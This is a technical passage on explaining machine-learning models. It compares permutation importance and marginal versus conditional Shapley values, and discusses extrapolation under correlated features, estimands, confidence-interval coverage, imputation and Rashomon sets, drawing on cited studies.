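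Both features are perfectly independent of the target only because the odds are even, so this case is an idealisation, as a pure suppressor is. But uneven odds make the SAP look more arbitrary. If $X_1$ equals 1 in 70% of cases and $X_2$ remains even, then $X_2$ becomes associated with the target and $X_1$ does not, even though the two features still play identical parts in producing the outcome. Under the SAP, which feature may count as important depends on how common each value is in the population.

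PatternLocal's test case has the same structure. Since $y$ is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, each of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ is independent of $y$ when taken alone, so all three fail the SAP as written. Gjølbye and colleagues treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as correct answers and $x_3$ as a false positive, although they too motivate their method by saying that highlighted features should depend on the target. Their classification seems right, so it must rest on something other than each feature's individual association with $y$.

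The requirement also can't simply be that a feature helps prediction once the others are known. That rule would keep both factors of the product, but it would also keep the suppressor, since $x_2$ helps once $x_1$ is known. The two cases differ in how the data arose. In the product example, arrows run from both features to the target, while the suppressor connects to the target only through a collider. Martin and Haufe therefore state the requirement in terms of the causal graph. Their modified Shapley values give zero to any feature that has no open path to the target, while both factors of the product keep their scores. This method requires an analyst to supply the graph, whereas a test of the SAP needs only labelled data.

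## Filling in missing features: the model's behaviour or the data's dependencies

In the suppressor example, marginal and conditional Shapley values gave different scores for the same input to the same model. A Shapley value depends on what the model would output if only some features were known, but a trained model needs a number for every feature. To measure what a patient's age contributes to a prediction, an analyst has to replace the age with another number, and the score depends on which number. Permutation importance, partial dependence and tests that delete features all have the same problem.

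The simplest way to fill in a missing feature is with a fixed baseline such as zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear model to show that this baseline can be arbitrary. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, but a score of −10 from an equivalent model if the data code men as 1. Using the column's mean avoids this, but the mean is halfway between male and female, a value that never occurs in the data. Most methods therefore draw the missing values from the data, and the analyst has to decide whether the drawn values should be consistent with the known ones.

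### Permuting correlated features

Permutation importance replaces a feature's values without regard to whether the new values are consistent with the other features. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

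To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known rule with ten features:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \varepsilon.$$

Every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The features are independent except for $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation is set by the parameter $\rho$. They trained linear regressions, small neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) on 2,000 observations, then ranked the features by permutation importance.

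With $\rho = 0$, all three kinds of model ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. With $\rho = 0.9$, the linear regressions still did, but the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one.

The rankings do not go wrong for the linear regressions because the expected permutation importance of a feature in such a model is $2\hat\beta_j^2$ times the feature's variance, whatever its correlation with the others. A plane fitted to data along a diagonal keeps the same slope in the corners that contain no data. A flexible learner need not, so the rankings go wrong only in the common case where the features are correlated and the learner is flexible.

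In a smaller experiment, Hooker and Mentch generated 200 points from $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, with an irrelevant second feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. A random forest was roughly right along the diagonal, where the data lie. In the empty corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, each tree predicts an average from a populated region, where both features may be high or both low. The forest's output there therefore changes with $x_2$, and shuffling $x_2$ raises the error even though the target doesn't depend on it. The predictions of neural networks trained on such data varied much more between networks in the corners than along the diagonal, so a score based on shuffling depends partly on which network the analyst trained.

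Hooker and Mentch found that larger samples removed the distortion for weak correlations but only reduced it for strong ones.

### Retraining and conditional permutation

Hooker and Mentch recommend two remedies. The first is to remove or shuffle the feature, train a new model and compare the two models' errors. The second is to keep the original model but draw each replacement value from the feature's distribution given the other features, so that a patient with the medical history of an eighty-year-old gets another plausible age for that history. The published version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), is subtitled "variable importance requires at least one more model". The extra model predicts either the target without the feature or the feature from the others.

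In the simulation, both remedies ranked the features the same way for all three kinds of model, but the ranking did not match the order of the coefficients. For a linear model, the conditional importance of a feature is $2\hat\beta_j^2$ times the variance that remains once the other features are known. With $\rho = 0.9$, $x_1$ keeps about a fifth of its variance, so its importance falls by the same factor. In the true linear rule, that puts $x_1$ below $x_7$, even though the coefficient of $x_7$ is half as large.

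Hooker and Mentch consider this expected, since $x_2$ can supply most of the information in $x_1$. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats the same effect as a serious underestimate. The disagreement is about what importance should mean. Conditional importance measures what a feature adds to the information in the others, not how strongly the model responds to it. Both thermometers in the earlier example would score zero, although the network would lose the patient's temperature if both broke. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated features together and retraining, because no combination of single-feature scores can recover their joint importance.

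They also tried retraining on real data about hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but quite low when they shuffled its values and retrained the forest, presumably because other features carry much of the same information. An analyst who used the first ranking to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher in the second.

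Extrapolation does not explain the whole difference between ordinary and conditional importance. Suppose the target is exactly $x_1$, the model is $f(x) = x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. This model is correct everywhere, including in regions with no data. Yet the ordinary permutation importance of $x_1$ is 2 and its conditional importance is $2(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.38$. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove more generally that even for a perfect predictor, the two measures equal different quantities when features are dependent.

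*TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether extrapolation has distorted a permutation score, which is useful because the scores alone can't show this. The paper also treats a large gap between ordinary and conditional scores as a sign of inflation, but the example above has a large gap with no extrapolation error.

### Marginal and conditional value functions

For Shapley values, the same choice appears in the value function $v(S)$, the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Writing $\bar S$ for the unknown features, the two main versions are

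$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The marginal version keeps the unknown features' dependence on each other but breaks their dependence on the known ones, while the conditional version keeps both. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same result.

Lundberg and Lee, who popularised Shapley values in machine learning in 2017, defined their scores using conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so their SHAP software approximated them with marginal expectations. Much of the later debate has been about whether this approximation is a flaw or whether the marginal version is the right quantity to compute.

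The model $f(x) = x_1$ illustrates the difference. Suppose both features are standard normal with correlation $r$, so the best guess of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $r x_2$.

| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | 0 | $r x_2$ |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

With the marginal version, revealing $x_2$ never changes anything, so the Shapley values are $x_1$ and 0. With the conditional version, $x_2$ contributes $r x_2$ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. The average over the two orders is

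$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \frac{r x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{r x_2}{2}.$$

If $r = 0.9$ and both features equal 1, the marginal scores are 1 and 0, and the conditional scores are 0.55 and 0.45. As $r$ approaches 1, the conditional scores approach an equal split, even though the model's formula doesn't contain $x_2$. If $r$ stays at 0.9 but $x_2$ is −1, the conditional scores are 1.45 and −0.45, because someone who saw only $x_2$ would have expected a low output.

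### The case for fidelity to the model

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to the 0.45. They call a feature a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output, and they think it natural to require that dummies get a score of zero. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients from ten features. The fitting procedure kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but conditional Shapley values also gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

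This is consistent with the theorem that analysts cite in favour of Shapley values. One of the theorem's axioms gives zero to any player that contributes nothing to the value function $v$, but in the table above $x_2$ does change the conditional $v$. We therefore can't use the theorem to choose a value function. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, for which they prove a uniqueness result stated in terms of the model.

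Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a causal argument. They distinguish a patient's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the computer. Those numbers cause the model's output, however the true features affect one another. If we set some of the numbers by hand, the others keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output is exactly the marginal $v(S)$, which we can compute without knowing anything about causes in the world.

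Because of this argument, much of the literature calls marginal Shapley values "interventional" and conditional ones "observational". "Interventional" is easy to misread, because the intervention is on the model's inputs, not on the patient. In the critical-care example, marginal values would correctly show that the drug raises the network's output, even if the drug saves lives. Chen, Covert and colleagues use "marginal" to avoid this ambiguity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still recommends "interventional" values for causal reasoning when the features can be set independently, but even then the scores describe the causes of a prediction, not of an outcome.

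Janzing and colleagues also run experiments, but these are weaker than their argument. They use linear models and take the true contribution of feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is its coefficient. Marginal Shapley values come much closer to this than conditional ones. But for a linear model this formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments show how much the two kinds of score differ but can't show which is right.

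### The case for fidelity to the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is irrelevant to explaining its predictions. Such inputs lie outside the data manifold, the region of feature space that real data occupy. The model has no training data there, and two models can make the same predictions on every real record while differing arbitrarily elsewhere.

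The two thermometers from the earlier example always agree, and their readings are scaled to have a mean of zero. The three models below give the same output for every patient. The scores are for a patient whose readings are both 1.

| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 10 and −9 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

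Frye and colleagues consider it an advantage that conditional values are the same for all three models. This is reasonable for a scientist, since all three contain the same information about the patients. The hospital that maintains the thermometers would disagree, because if the first thermometer starts to read 0.1 too high, the third model's output rises by 1, and only the marginal scores reveal this risk.

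Still, marginal values are not a good way to search for such faults, because they average the model's output over possible and impossible records in proportions that nobody chose. Frye and colleagues point out that this isn't a controlled study of how the model depends on its inputs.

They also give an example where the marginal scores are hard to defend. They generated records with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden binary value. In 1% of the records, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made these records outliers. A model detected the outliers with perfect accuracy. An explanation of an outlier should presumably score the first five features highest. The marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, while the conditional scores failed far less often.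 Mixing values from different records breaks the correlations that define a normal record, so the marginal calculation itself produced outliers. This is strong evidence for conditional scores when the prediction is about dependencies among features, as in outlier detection, but weaker evidence for other tasks.

If the model is optimal, conditional values also have a clear meaning. Suppose $f(x)$ is the true probability of the outcome given all the features. Averaging it over the unknown features, given the known ones, gives the true probability given only the known ones:

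$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = P(Y = 1 \mid X_S = x_S).$$

The scores then describe how the information in the features relates to the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data by predicting whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and used Shapley values to divide the gains in accuracy among the features. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the single forest that used all ten features, but not with its marginal scores.

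### Hidden dependence on a protected attribute

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from considering fairness. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but its average marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that the marginal scores hide a remaining bias.

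Sundararajan and Najmi describe the reverse mistake. Suppose a rule forbids a model from using some attribute, and the model doesn't use it. Conditional values may still give the attribute a large score, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

Each criticism is right about the question it addresses. Editing the sex field no longer changes the second network's output, so the field's marginal score of zero is correct. The conditional score reflects the information about sex in the other features. A marginal score of zero alongside a substantial conditional score is a reason to look for a proxy, but the conditional score alone doesn't show that the proxy is illegitimate or intentional.

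Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero, but its correlation with the inputs gave it a nonzero conditional score. They note that simply analysing correlations could also reveal such proxies.

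The model's owner may also want to mislead the investigator. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that explanations computed from unrealistic inputs can be manipulated so that a model that discriminates against real people appears harmless. A marginal score of zero is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a party with an interest in the result.

### Chen and colleagues' two experiments

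In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues try to settle the choice according to the application. In their first experiment, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their means in that order and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking.

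The result was guaranteed because the log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features. Setting $x_j$ to its mean $\mu_j$ lowers them by $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is the marginal Shapley value of $x_j$, so no other ranking can do better on this test. For example, let the log-odds be $x_1 + 0.4x_3$, where $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with an unused feature $x_2$, and $x_3$ is independent of both. If all three features equal 1 and their means are 0, the marginal scores are 1, 0 and 0.4, and the conditional scores are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4. An applicant who follows the conditional ranking will change $x_2$ second, which doesn't affect the log-odds.

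Chen and colleagues give essentially this explanation themselves, so the experiment is better read as an illustration than as evidence. It shows that marginal values suit an applicant who asks which entries drove the bank's score, but not that she can change one entry without affecting the others, or that doing so would make her more likely to repay.

The second experiment is more informative because its outcome was not fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using conditional values and once using marginal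 ones. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking at each position in the list. Both did better than a random ranking, which would find about four of the 40 in its first hundred genes.

The $x_1$ and $x_2$ example shows why this can happen. If the Lasso keeps the wrong gene of a correlated pair, the right gene's marginal score is zero, but its conditional score may be almost as high as the kept gene's. But if the Lasso keeps the right gene, the other gene gets almost as high a conditional score despite having no effect. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on the correlations and on how often the Lasso keeps the wrong gene. One simulation on one dataset can't show that the gains are usually larger.

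It also can't show that conditional values identify causes. Chen and colleagues say this application aims to learn about the true data-generating process, but Freiesleben and colleagues' point against Watson applies here too. Conditional values can flag a causal gene for further testing, but they can't distinguish it from a correlated gene that has no effect.

A further result suggests that changing the model can be an alternative to changing the value function. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an Elastic Net, a regression whose penalty tends to spread weight across correlated genes. Marginal values for this model recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values for the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values for the Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

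Their conclusion that the choice depends on the application is broadly right, but one application can raise several questions, and the choice depends on which is being asked. A bank may need marginal values to tell an applicant which entries mattered and conditional values to look for a proxy for sex. A biologist may want marginal values to check whether her model relies on a faulty measurement before she uses it to learn about the disease.

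### Estimating conditional values

Marginal values are easy to estimate. The analyst fills in the unknown features from a random sample of real records and averages the outputs. Conditional values require records that match the known features, and there may not be any. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall, when probably nobody else in the data has exactly that height.

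Sundararajan and Najmi show that exact matching can fail when each of a patient's values is unique in the data. The first feature revealed then identifies the patient and receives all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model computes. Accepting approximate matches avoids this extreme result, but in their diabetes example the scores changed with how close a match had to be.

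To get around the problem, Frye and colleagues propose training either a generative model that produces plausible values for the unknown features or a surrogate that reproduces the original model's average output when some inputs are hidden. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider these the most promising approaches, but warn that their accuracy is hard to judge because the true conditional expectations are unknown except in simple cases such as synthetic data. A conditional explanation can therefore be wrong because the generative model or surrogate, which the reader never sees, is inaccurate.

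Recent work has made conditional methods more practical. A common way to permute a feature conditionally is to predict it from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and add them back. Borgonovo and colleagues show that for two uniform features with a correlation of 0.95, this puts some points outside the range of the data. Their version converts each feature to a normal scale using its ranks, shuffles the errors on that scale and converts back, so no value leaves the observed range. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features are jointly normal on the converted scale, an assumption that does not fit a rule such as "men are never pregnant".

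*xplainfi* (2026), an R package, also supports options between ordinary and conditional permutation. The analyst chooses which features the replacement values must be consistent with. For instance, she could shuffle blood pressure only among patients of similar age, which preserves its link with age but not with weight. The choice is then explicit and she can vary it, but she still has to justify it.

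Recent papers also address statistical error. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) notes that ordinary permutation importance fails to control false positives when features are highly correlated, and develops inference for the conditional version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides confidence intervals for conditional Shapley importance across a whole dataset. Existing packages, including *xplainfi*, do not offer such intervals with established guarantees. These intervals measure only the precision of the estimate, so the analyst still has to judge whether conditional importance answers her question.

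The simpler methods can produce clearer explanations, as well as being easier to estimate. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several kinds of Shapley explanation for clarity. They gave the highest rating to a variant that draws every unknown feature independently of all the others, which produces even more impossible records than the marginal version. The paper suggests that people may find it easier to follow an account of the model than one of complex dependencies. If so, the explanations that are easiest to understand may be those that depend most on inputs that never occur in the data.

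## Treating an explanation as an estimate of a stated quantity

Many disagreements over how to fill in missing features arise because analysts compute a score first and decide afterwards what it measures. Statisticians usually start by naming an estimand, a well-defined quantity in the population such as the average height of adults, and then look for a way to estimate it from data. They can then ask how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value.

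Freiesleben and colleagues want explanations used for scientific inference to follow the same order. The analyst states a question about the features and the target, shows that the optimal predictor would answer it, and treats the explanation of the trained model as an estimate of that answer. An auditor needs this procedure less, because she can often get her answers by querying the model.

### Five steps from a question to an interval

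Their example is a researcher called Laura who wants to know how students' language skills relate to their mathematical skills. She has data from Portuguese schools, including grades in Portuguese and mathematics on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear regression on the Portuguese grade alone gives

$$\hat y = 10.46 + 0.77\,(x_p - 12.55),$$

where 12.55 is the average Portuguese grade. She can read an answer off this equation. Students who are one point better in Portuguese tend to be 0.77 points better in mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. But the answer is only as good as the assumption that the relationship is a straight line.

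Laura then trains a neural network on all the available features, including some that the regression lacked. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error shrinks from about 4 grade points to about 3. We can't tell how much of this gain comes from the network's flexibility and how much from the extra features. The network predicts better, but nothing inside it corresponds to the 0.77. Whether a large weight raises or lowers the predicted grade depends on all the other weights. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose a five-step way to learn from the network as a whole.

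Laura first writes her question as a formula, $Q = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$, the expected mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade. She could instead have asked how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades among students who are alike in every other recorded way, and the answer might be quite different.

The second step is to show that the optimal predictor can answer the question. Write $m$ for the optimal predictor and $\hat m$ for the trained network. Laura used squared error, so $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. This takes all the features into account, while her question mentions only one. The tower rule of probability connects the two. It says that we can find the average of a large group by averaging the averages of its subgroups, weighted by their size:

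$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \,\big|\, X_p\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_p].$$

To calculate this, Laura needs $m$ and the distribution of the other features among students with the same Portuguese grade. Suppose the only other feature that matters is whether a student has failed a class before. Among students with a 14 in Portuguese, 10% have failed one, and $m$ predicts a mathematics grade of 8 for them and 13 for the rest. The answer for a Portuguese grade of 14 is $0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 13 = 12.5$. Ordinary partial dependence would instead use the share of students in the whole school who have failed a class. If that share is 30%, it gives 11.5, which is a point below what students with a 14 in Portuguese get on average.

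This step rules out some questions. A network trained on squared error approximates average grades, so Laura can't learn from it alone how widely grades vary among similar students. She also can't use it alone to answer the earlier question about tutoring in Portuguese, because that question is causal.

The third step turns the derivation into a recipe that works on any model:

$$g(\hat m)(x_p) = \mathbb{E}[\hat m(X) \mid X_p = x_p].$$

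This is the conditional version of partial dependence. Freiesleben and colleagues require the recipe to be continuous, so that a model close to the optimal predictor gives an answer close to the right one. They measure the distance between two models as the average difference in their outputs over the real distribution of features. The three two-thermometer models gave the same output for every patient, so the distance between them is zero, but their marginal scores for the first thermometer were 1, 0 and 10. Marginal scores are therefore not continuous in this sense. In the debate about missing features, this gives scientists who want to learn about patients a reason to prefer conditional methods, and the reason doesn't depend on any view of what "importance" ought to mean.

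In the fourth step, Laura estimates the answer from data by averaging the network's outputs over students with the same Portuguese grade. Some grades are rare, so she adds six copies of the data, each with every Portuguese grade shifted up or down by one, two or three points. She justifies this by pointing to the noise in how teachers grade. But the shifts change what she is estimating. Her estimate at 14 now includes students whose real grades run from 11 to 17, with the grade in the record changed to 14. If she allowed larger and larger shifts, every student would eventually count at every grade, and the result would be ordinary partial dependence.

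Laura's last step is to quantify the uncertainty, which comes from the gap between the network and the optimal predictor and from the limited data on which she evaluates the network. Most of it comes from the gap. Her intervals are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where she has few students. She can be fairly confident about the relationship in the middle of the range, but she shouldn't draw conclusions from the apparent flattening at both ends of the curve.

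Laura could answer her question without a network. It involves only two columns of the data, so she could average the real mathematics grades at each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues don't claim that her problem requires machine learning, and they advise against the method when an analyst can compute the quantity more reliably by other means. They argue that a model is useful when features are easy to collect but the target is hard to measure or lies in the future, because the model can fill in the missing targets.

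Writing down the quantity can also reveal mistakes in the use of familiar methods. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest conditional permutation importance for measuring how much worse we could predict the target without a certain feature. Under squared error, losing feature $j$ raises the lowest achievable error by $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-j})]$. But replacing the feature with a random plausible value raises the error of the optimal predictor $m$ by twice that amount, because the replacement adds variation. The ranking of features stays the same, but anyone who reads the score as the increase in error from dropping a feature will overestimate that increase by a factor of two.

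### What separates an estimate from the truth

*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to two methods that scientists already use to draw conclusions about the world. It defines the true partial dependence as the curve obtained by applying the usual formula to the optimal predictor $m$ instead of the trained model $\hat m$, and it defines the true permutation importance in the same way. Both have marginal and conditional versions, but the true marginal version may not exist when features are dependent. For example, there is no average outcome for pregnant men.

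Suppose we could train the same kind of model on many fresh samples. The partial dependence curves would differ from each other, and their average might also differ from the true curve. At each value $x$ of the feature, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(PD_m(x) - PD_{\hat m}(x))^2\bigr] = \bigl(PD_m(x) - \mathbb{E}[PD_{\hat m}(x)]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\bigl[PD_{\hat m}(x)\bigr].$$

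The expectations are over training samples. The squared term on the right is the bias of the learning algorithm, and the other term is the variance across retrained models. The analyst computes each curve by averaging over a finite number of records, which adds Monte Carlo error. Evaluating a fixed model on more records reduces only this error.

An interval for a single model covers only the Monte Carlo error, which is enough for an audit of that model but can make a scientist overconfident. Molnar and colleagues give an example with data on 918 patients, in which a random forest predicted heart disease slightly better than a logistic regression. A single forest relied heavily on cholesterol and a resting electrocardiogram, according to conditional permutation importance. When they averaged over 15 retrained forests, sex and a measurement taken during exercise replaced these two near the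 top. Only the type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram had intervals that excluded zero. A scientist who had trained only one forest might have published a finding about cholesterol that retraining would not have reproduced.

Retraining reveals variance, but it can't reveal bias. If the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that its models equal $m$ on average over training samples, then the partial dependence curves are unbiased too. If it is biased, the effect on importance can be easy to calculate. It follows from one of Molnar and colleagues' theorems that, under squared error, the conditional importance of feature $j$ in a trained model is

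$$2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(m(X), \hat m(X) \mid X_{-j})\bigr],$$

while the true value has $m$ in place of $\hat m$. Suppose a penalty on large weights has shrunk the model to $\hat m = 0.8\,m$. Every importance score is then 20% too low, and no amount of evaluation data will correct this.

Marginal importance has another problem when features are dependent. The preprint of the same title, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), shows that even an unbiased algorithm then gives a score that is wrong on average by

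$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\hat m(\tilde X))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\hat m(X))\bigr],$$

where $\tilde X$ is a record after shuffling and the variances are across retrained models. The score is too high if the models disagree more about shuffled records than about real ones, as Hooker and Mentch's neural networks did. The formula probably understates the problem, because it assumes that the models are right on average even in regions where they have no training data.

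### How often the intervals are right

Most scientists have only one dataset, so they retrain their models on random parts of it. These parts overlap, which makes the models more alike than models trained on fresh data would be, and the intervals come out too narrow. Molnar and colleagues borrow a correction that Nadeau and Bengio devised for estimates of prediction error. If $k$ retrained models give estimates $e_1, \ldots, e_k$ with mean $\bar e$, the corrected variance of the mean is

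$$\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) \frac{1}{k - 1} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (e_i - \bar e)^2.$$

Without the correction, the bracket would contain only $1/k$. With 15 models, each trained on 63.2% of the data and tested on the rest, the correction makes the variance nearly ten times larger and the intervals about three times wider.

Molnar and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,000 records that followed the rule $y = x_1 - x_2 + \varepsilon$, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. They retrained models on bootstrap samples, which draw records with replacement. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained its target value.

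| Model | Partial dependence, uncorrected | Partial dependence, corrected | Importance, uncorrected | Importance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 41% | 89% | 25% | 68% |
| Random forest | 38% | 87% | 42% | 90% |
| Decision tree | 57% | 96% | 42% | 90% |

The uncorrected interval for importance in a linear regression missed the true value three times out of four. When every model had fresh data, coverage was close to 95% throughout, so the overlap between the models' data explains the failures. Retraining more models made coverage worse, because the intervals kept narrowing although the data contained no further information. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 retrained models.

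These percentages can mislead, however, because the value that the intervals were supposed to contain was the average over retrained models, not the truth. The simulations also included the rule

$$y = x_1 - \sqrt{1 - x_2} + x_3 x_4 + (x_4/10)^2 + \varepsilon,$$

with independent features between 0 and 1. A linear regression can't represent this rule, but its intervals still reached about 95% coverage with fresh data. The true importance of $x_3$ works out at 0.056, while the best linear approximation gives it 0.042. With enough data, the intervals would close in on 0.042 and exclude the truth. The earlier example in which the target was the product of two features, each equal to 1 or −1, is worse. The true importance of each feature is 2, but a linear regression would give both a score of about zero, with a very narrow interval.

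In another experiment, Molnar and colleagues did compare the intervals with the true values. The data followed a linear rule with five features, which suited both of the models they tried, and the corrected intervals for partial dependence contained the true values 95% to 97% of the time. The procedure therefore works when the learning algorithm suits the data. Intervals based only on the uncertainty in the linear model's coefficients contained them about 35% of the time, because they ignored the Monte Carlo error.

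A scientist usually can't verify this. Freiesleben and colleagues say that Laura's combined intervals assume an unbiased algorithm and that she can't test this assumption. She can't tell from her network's test error of 8.9 how close the network is to optimal, because the error includes variation in grades that no model could predict from these features. The network is nearly optimal if that variation accounts for 8.5 of the 8.9, but far from optimal if it accounts for only 4.

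Laura can still test one consequence of the assumption. If her curve is right, it should match the average mathematics grade of real students at each Portuguese grade, within sampling error. This check works for any question she could have answered without the network, given enough labelled data. It is most useful when she has labels for a random sample of students and wants to extend the answer to the rest. For a quantity that depends on many features, there is no simple average to compare against, so she has to rely more on the assumption.

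### Missing values add uncertainty

The intervals so far also assume complete records. Hospital data and surveys usually have gaps, and analysts often fill each gap with a single guess and treat it as observed. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested how this affects intervals for partial dependence, permutation importance and average Shapley values.

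The study removed 10%, 20% or 40% of the values from simulated data and filled the gaps in four ways. Two methods each produced a single completed dataset, one using the column's mean and the other using a random forest's predictions. The other two used multiple imputation, which produces several completed datasets with different plausible values. The analyst repeats the whole analysis on each dataset, and the final variance includes the differences between the results.

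Filling in each missing value with a single guess generally gave intervals that were too narrow, and using the mean gave particularly poor coverage for importance and Shapley values. In most cases, only multiple imputation came close to the nominal 95%. It sometimes covered the right value more often than the complete data did, which Golchian and Wright attribute to two errors cancelling out, because multiple imputation overestimated the variance and the bootstrap underestimated it. They warn that these errors may not cancel in practice. As in the earlier simulations, the right value was the average over retrained models, so good coverage doesn't rule out bias.

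They also removed 40% of the values from a dataset of 1,599 red wines, in which the task was to predict quality from chemical measurements. The mean squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with multiple imputation and 0.48 with mean imputation. These differences are modest, so a scientist who checked only the prediction error might not have noticed how mean imputation changed the explanation. It drastically reduced the importance of alcohol, the strongest predictor, because replacing high and low alcohol values with average ones hides most of the feature's effect. It also made the intervals narrower than with complete data, so the analysis looked more certain even though it had less data.

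### Importance across all models that predict well

Retraining shows how much a score varies when the data change, but the analyst's choice of algorithm affects it too. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, therefore consider every model in a chosen class that predicts nearly as well as some reference model. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If $L(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$, the set contains every $f$ in the class $\mathcal{F}$ with

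$$L(f) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon,$$

where the analyst chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$.

They measure how much one model relies on a feature by dividing its loss after shuffling the feature by its ordinary loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. The lowest and highest ratios in the Rashomon set form a range, which they call model class reliance. If the lowest ratio is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the highest ratio is close to 1, an analyst can drop the feature with little increase in loss, whichever of these models she uses.

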